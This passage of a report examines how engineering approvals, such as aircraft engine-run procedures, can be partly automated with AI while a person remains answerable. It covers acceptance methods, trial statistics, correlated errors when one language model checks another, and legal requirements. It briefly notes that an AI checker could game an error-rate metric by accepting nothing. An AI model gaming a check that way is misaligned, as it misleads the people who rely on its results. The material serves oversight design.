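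That benefit largely disappears if a person still has to check every case. AtkinsRéalis reports saving about 20 percent of engineers' time with a tool that leaves every decision to them, and the Idaho analysts expected to save about half by correcting AI drafts. The estimated saving for planning reaches 99.1 percent only because it allows almost no time for anyone to read the result. These figures describe different jobs, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the largest savings come from removing the reviewer. A plant manager who bought a tool expecting to save 99 percent would have a strong incentive to treat the remaining signatures as a formality.

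## How can approval be partly automated while a person stays answerable?

A signature on an engine-run procedure covers many smaller tasks, such as looking up the brake limits, adding up the thrust, making sure the cited manuals are current and thinking about what might go wrong on the ramp. Software is good at some of these tasks and poor at others, so it makes sense to decide how to accept each one instead of whether to trust AI with the whole procedure. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, by Puxue Tan of Queen's University Belfast (October 2026), sets out a formal method for doing this.

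### Five ways to accept a piece of work

Tan divides a job into workflow units, each small enough that one method of acceptance suits the whole unit. A test report, for example, would be at least two units, because a program can compare its numbers with the source files but an engineer has to judge whether it is clear and complete. Each unit gets one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it guarantees |
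|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | AI produces the work, and a fixed program accepts it only if it passes every test | The work meets the written test, if the program is sound |
| Calibrated statistics | AI's work gets a score, and experts' verdicts on past cases set the pass mark | A limit on the error rate, for one kind of work and one version of the AI |
| Human judgement | An authorised person accepts AI's draft, or does the work with AI's advice | An authorised person made the decision |
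| Conventional tool | An established program does the work | AI has not replaced the tool |
| No AI | People usually do the work | AI contributed nothing |

If an established program already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, the organisation keeps the program. If AI can help but its output isn't allowed to become the final result, the organisation uses it only for advice. Otherwise the organisation looks for a deterministic check that has already been written, then for calibrated statistics, and relies on human judgement if it has neither.

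The organisation also records the requirement, the evidence that the acceptance method works, and what will happen if the AI's output fails. If any of the evidence is missing, the work continues without AI.

### A wing spar and 23 checks

Tan tried the method on a 2.4-metre segment of wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The analysis had 17 units, of which one used a deterministic check, six used conventional tools and ten relied on human judgement.

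Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote a program that generates the segment's shape. The model had no access to the checking software or the reference design. Tan had already tested the software on 15 deliberately flawed designs, including one with a hole a millimetre out of place, and it had rejected them all. The model's program passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed three times, an engineer would have had to write a program that passed the same checks.

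Conventional software then calculated the stresses. The highest stress that counted towards the result was 246.5 megapascals, little more than half the limit of 469, yet the evaluation program would not pass it. Such software divides the metal into small elements, and a reliable answer should hardly change when engineers use more of them. Tan had set a tolerance of 5 percent in advance. Going from about 12,000 elements to 47,000 raised the stress from 182.6 to 246.5:

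(246.5 − 182.6) ÷ 246.5 ≈ 26 percent

All four stress criteria therefore went to human judgement. Tan recorded the problem as a limitation and left a better model for a later study. The buckling criteria passed because their results were both steady and favourable.

The stress rule excluded a zone at the clamped end of the spar, where Tan expected a misleading peak. The peak that caused the trouble appeared at the other end, where the load enters. After seeing this, Tan kept the rule unchanged rather than extending the excluded zone.

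The demonstration shows that a person can carry out the method, but it provides little evidence about whether the method makes engineering safer. Tan designed the framework, approved the criteria and made the final judgements, and there was only one run, with no comparison group. One accepted program is not enough to estimate how often the model fails. The method also does not show that 17 acceptable units make a safe wing. Tan does not claim certification or a saving in time.

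Tan went through 22 items in an earlier record of the same analysis, from April 2026, and found that none met the framework's standard of evidence. Some checks presented there as formal or statistical verification were actually human judgements that nobody had documented.

### When a correct check tests the wrong thing

Engineers can sometimes prove that a checking program applies its written test correctly, but they can rarely prove that the test captures a requirement written in ordinary language. A sound checker may therefore apply a test that doesn't match what people need.

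Suppose the parking brakes on the contractor's four-engine aircraft can resist 60,000 pounds of thrust, and a safety rule allows 80 percent of that, or 48,000 pounds. The revised procedure runs four engines at 12,000 pounds each. A program adds up the thrust, gets exactly 48,000 and passes the draft.

On ice, though, the tyres may slide while the brakes are still holding. If the braked wheels carry 250,000 pounds and the coefficient of friction is 0.1, the tyres can resist only this much:

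0.1 × 250,000 = 25,000 pounds

The program's arithmetic is faultless, but the aircraft slides across the ramp.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) see the same pattern in aviation. They argue that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements, and that the failures lay in the requirements. Their example is MCAS on the 737 MAX, where the requirements did not deal with a fault in a single sensor. The claim makes sense only for engineered systems such as flight controls, since it does not fit the missing bolts at Renton. But it suggests that better checkers alone would not have prevented the MCAS crashes.

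Having a person approve the test helps only if they notice what is missing. Tan, for example, had approved the stress rule before the run. Human judgement in the framework also guarantees only that an authorised person decided, as the ministry's team did with the Nimrod safety case.

Dividing the work between machines and people can leave something unchecked. If the GFR reads only what the machines have not checked, and the list of remaining questions omits ice, nobody considers ice. Tan therefore requires evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement, though people usually have to judge that coverage too.

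### Three thousand clean results, or three hundred thousand

Where no deterministic check exists, an organisation might test the AI on many past cases and count its failures. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the calculation that gave 2,995 tests for a rocket's safety system leads to a simple limit on how high the failure rate could plausibly be:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 cases a year |
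|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 years |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 300 years |

One failure would raise the first number to about 4,700. Only cases the system accepts count as trials, so if it refers half of all cases to people, the organisation needs twice as many cases. The framework also sets a minimum share of cases that the system must accept, because otherwise a system could avoid mistakes by accepting nothing.

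The formula assumes that every trial involves the same kind of work and the same version of the AI. If the developer replaces the model after 2,900 clean trials, the count restarts at zero because the old results do not measure the new model, though it may well be better. Changing the task causes the same problem, since thousands of good procedures for towing aircraft are weak evidence about procedures for running four engines on ice. The trials must also be independent, and three thousand revisions copied from one template may be closer to a single trial.

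Somebody must also know the right answer in each trial. If the experts who judge the results miss half the flaws, a clean record may only mean that they overlooked the failures. A program could run 300,000 trials overnight if it could work out the right answers itself, but then the organisation could probably use that program as a deterministic check.

### Asking a second model

Having another AI model review the first one's work would be quicker, but it helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33 percent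 of the time.

Suppose two models both get 20 such questions wrong. Comparing their answers would expose about 13 of the errors if they chose wrong answers at random, but only 8 at the average rate of agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but buying from two companies does not eliminate shared errors. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. When the study used models to mark each other's answers, they scored models weaker than themselves too high because they accepted wrong answers that they shared. They also scored stronger models too low, so a checking model that is weaker than the drafting model may send back correct work.

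These were multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old. The 60 percent applies only to cases where both models are wrong. A pair of better models could both be wrong less often, and so let fewer errors through in total.

An organisation can measure how much more often its checker misses the drafter's errors than other errors. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the drafter's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. The earlier pair of tools that shared a model, with miss rates of 40 and 5 percent, would score 8, while independent tools would score 1. The organisation should repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

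Combining different models helps. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that diversity makes systems more reliable, but warn against assuming that the versions fail independently. Where one exists, a calculation program or a document register is a safer second check because it does not share a language model's error patterns.

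### Evidence, time and the power to refuse

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that whoever signs off an AI system's work needs evidence, time and the power to act, including by overriding or stopping the system. Otherwise the signer risks becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

The evidence has to include something from outside the AI's own record. Li and colleagues give the example of a reference in a scientific paper. A real reference and an invented one can look identical on the page, so no checker that reads only the page can tell them apart. A procedure may likewise call for chocks that hold 50,000 pounds whether or not the site owns any. To find out, the GFR's team would have to check the equipment store or ask someone who has checked it.

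The signer also needs enough time to read the draft and investigate any doubts. Ghanem requires the time available for a decision to exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. If work arrives too fast for that, the organisation should reduce the number of decisions rather than rush them.

The approval record can show whether a GFR uses the power to refuse. If 2 percent of an AI tool's drafts are dangerously flawed and a GFR has approved 500 in a row, about ten flawed procedures have probably gone into use.

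A long AI task may also need checks before the final signature. Li and colleagues give a formula for how many steps an AI should take between checks. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right and the organisation wants at least a 90 percent chance that all the steps between checks are right, the AI can take at most 10 steps between checks, because 0.99¹⁰ is just over 0.90. A review with 80 such steps would need eight checks.

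Li and colleagues call for a final signature where the governing rules require an answerable person, so their argument cannot justify that requirement. They also acknowledge that human checks may not work. One analysis they cite pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. A signature may therefore make someone accountable without making decisions more accurate.

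### Dividing up the four-engine run

The work behind the contractor's four-engine revision might divide like this.

| Piece of work | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Write the revision | An AI agent drafts it, and the contractor's test engineer accepts or rewrites it |
| Confirm that every cited manual is current | A program compares the citations with the official register |
| Confirm that total thrust is within the limit | The contractor's existing calculation program |
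| Find steps that have disappeared from the old procedure | A program compares the two versions |
| Decide whether the limits suit this ramp, crew and aircraft | The contractor's engineers, then the government's specialists, with AI supplying accident reports |
| Decide whether to allow four-engine runs | The GFR |
| Sign the approval letter | The GFR |

Suppose the comparison program finds that the draft no longer assigns anyone to reduce thrust if the aircraft creeps. The draft goes back for correction before the GFR reviews it. The corrected version then passes every machine check, including the one for the thrust limit.

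The GFR then reads the draft and writes down any concerns before opening the AI's summary, as Ghanem recommends. One concern is that the draft doesn't mention ice, so the GFR asks a maintenance specialist, who explains that the tyres might slide at 25,000 pounds. The GFR approves the procedure on condition that crews never use it on an icy ramp. If the programme must run the engines on ice anyway, a more senior official decides whether to accept the risk.

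Software could prepare the procedure approval letter and attach the results of each check. DCMA already requires its staff to keep these letters as electronic records rather than on paper. The letter should identify the exact version of the draft, the checks it passed and any condition the GFR added. This seems possible under existing contracts, because the GFR still decides the case.

None of the work uses calibrated statistics. A contractor might write two or three four-engine procedures in a decade, far too few to measure a failure rate.

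### One signature for 400 revisions

If the contractor submits 600 revisions a year and each takes the GFR half an hour, reviewing them takes 300 hours. Suppose 400 of them only update the edition number of a cited manual. The GFR could sign a rule that lets software release such a revision if the new edition is in the official register and the wording of the cited pages has not changed.

Writing and testing the rule might take 40 hours in the first year, and auditing 20 of the releases might take another 20 hours. That would leave the GFR 240 hours for the other 200 revisions, which are the ones that need thought. Each would get 72 minutes, more than twice as long as without the rule.

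Suppose a new edition leaves the cited page unchanged but lowers the brake limit in an appendix that the page relies on. The software applies the rule correctly, releases a dozen outdated procedures, and an aircraft rolls into a hangar. The GFR must explain why the rule did not cover appendices. If the software had instead compared the wrong pages, whoever tested and ran it would have to answer for the error, and the GFR would have to justify relying on it. The contractor would have to answer for loading an old register.

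A GFR who signs a rule is therefore answerable for more at once than one who approves each revision, because a careless rule can affect 400 procedures instead of one. The audit may not catch the problem quickly. If 8 of the 400 releases are wrong, a random sample of 20 will miss all of them about two times in three.

The rule also has to do better than the GFR did on the same cases. Tan gives a formula for this. It assumes that the checker is sound and that people handle the rejected cases as well as before:

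improvement = share accepted × (old error rate on those cases − share of them that pass the test but fail the real requirement)

Suppose the GFR wrongly approved 1 percent of all revisions but only 0.2 percent of the edition updates, which are easy. If 0.5 percent of the updates that the software releases are unsafe, the result is ⅔ × (0.2 − 0.5), or −0.2 percentage points. The site would have about one more bad procedure a year, even though 0.5 percent is lower than the GFR's overall rate of 1 percent.

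Ghanem would let machines act alone mainly where somebody can quickly undo their mistakes. He developed this approach for software security and accepts that physical systems need separate treatment. Nobody can undo an engine run, but the GFR can withdraw a revision before a crew uses it. The rule could therefore delay each release by two days while the GFR's office checks a sample. Ghanem also wants people to decide on every change to such a rule and every replacement of the model. It would be sensible for the rule to expire when its signer leaves, so that the next GFR has to read it.

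It is uncertain whether existing contracts allow such a rule. The combined instruction requires the GFR to approve changes in writing. A contractor could argue that the signed rule gives this approval in advance, but after an accident the government might reply, as the tax office did in *Pintarich*, that no official had made a decision on the particular change.

### What would have to change in the law

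Fully automated approval would need different changes in each sector.

| Work | Text that reserves the decision for people | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft maintenance | 14 CFR 43.7 and 43.9, and the certificate rules in Parts 65 and 145 | The list of approvers, and the need for a signature and certificate number |
| EU aircraft maintenance | Part-145's rule that certifying staff verify the work and release the aircraft | Release would no longer need certifying staff |
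| US military contracts | The combined instruction and, for flights, *Ground and Flight Risk* | The need for a GFR's approval, in new and existing contracts |
| US military risk acceptance | The Defense Department's instruction on engineering | Software would need authority to accept at least some risks |
| US nuclear procedures | Criterion VI of Appendix B, with the plant's quality programme and technical specifications | "Authorised personnel" would have to include software, or give way to another control |
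| British nuclear procedures | Licence condition 12 and the site's own arrangements under condition 24 | Approval would no longer be a duty only for suitably qualified people |
| US gas pipelines, where states require a seal | State engineering laws | An automated check would replace the engineer's seal |

Some decisions would need less change to automate, and may well be automated first. Section 50.59 does not specify who signs an evaluation, so a nuclear company could automate much of that review by rewriting its own procedures, though it would still answer for a wrong result. The rule on certifying refinery procedures also lets the employer choose who signs.

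In defence, DCMA could not make the change by rewriting its own manual, because the manual places no requirements on contractors. The manual describes how the agency handles contract changes that might affect liability for aircraft. The head of the agency's aircraft operations command gets comments from the armed service concerned, and the contracting officers then decide whether the contract change is appropriate.

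The strongest reason to change these texts is that many assume a person is the best available check. If a machine makes fewer errors than a person on a well-defined task, requiring a person to decide each case could lead to more deaths and higher costs. As models improve, this may apply to more tasks. Ghanem predicts that when volumes are high, auditing a sample of automated decisions will catch more errors than having a person approve every case. Nobody has tested this directly, but it is plausible given how often people miss rare errors.

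The evidence does not yet support removing people from approvals that call for broad judgement. Nobody has a written test for "safe", the model changes before enough trials without errors can accumulate, and a second model used to check the first may make the same mistakes. Without a human signer, the company would still be accountable, but investigators might find that nobody had considered the particular procedure. Reviewers who stop doing the work would also lose the skill to resume it.

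Under military contracts, the government bears most of the loss when an aircraft crashes on a flight that its own official approved. If the contractor's software could give that approval, the government would bear most of the loss from mistakes by software it did not control. The government could gain control by running the software itself, but a faulty approval could then lead to a dispute over whether the government was negligent.

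A narrower reform would bring many of the benefits. The combined instruction could allow a GFR to approve defined classes of change in advance, with written limits, an expiry date and regular audits. Contractors could then rely on a revision released under that approval, and the government could not argue after a crash that the GFR had never approved it.
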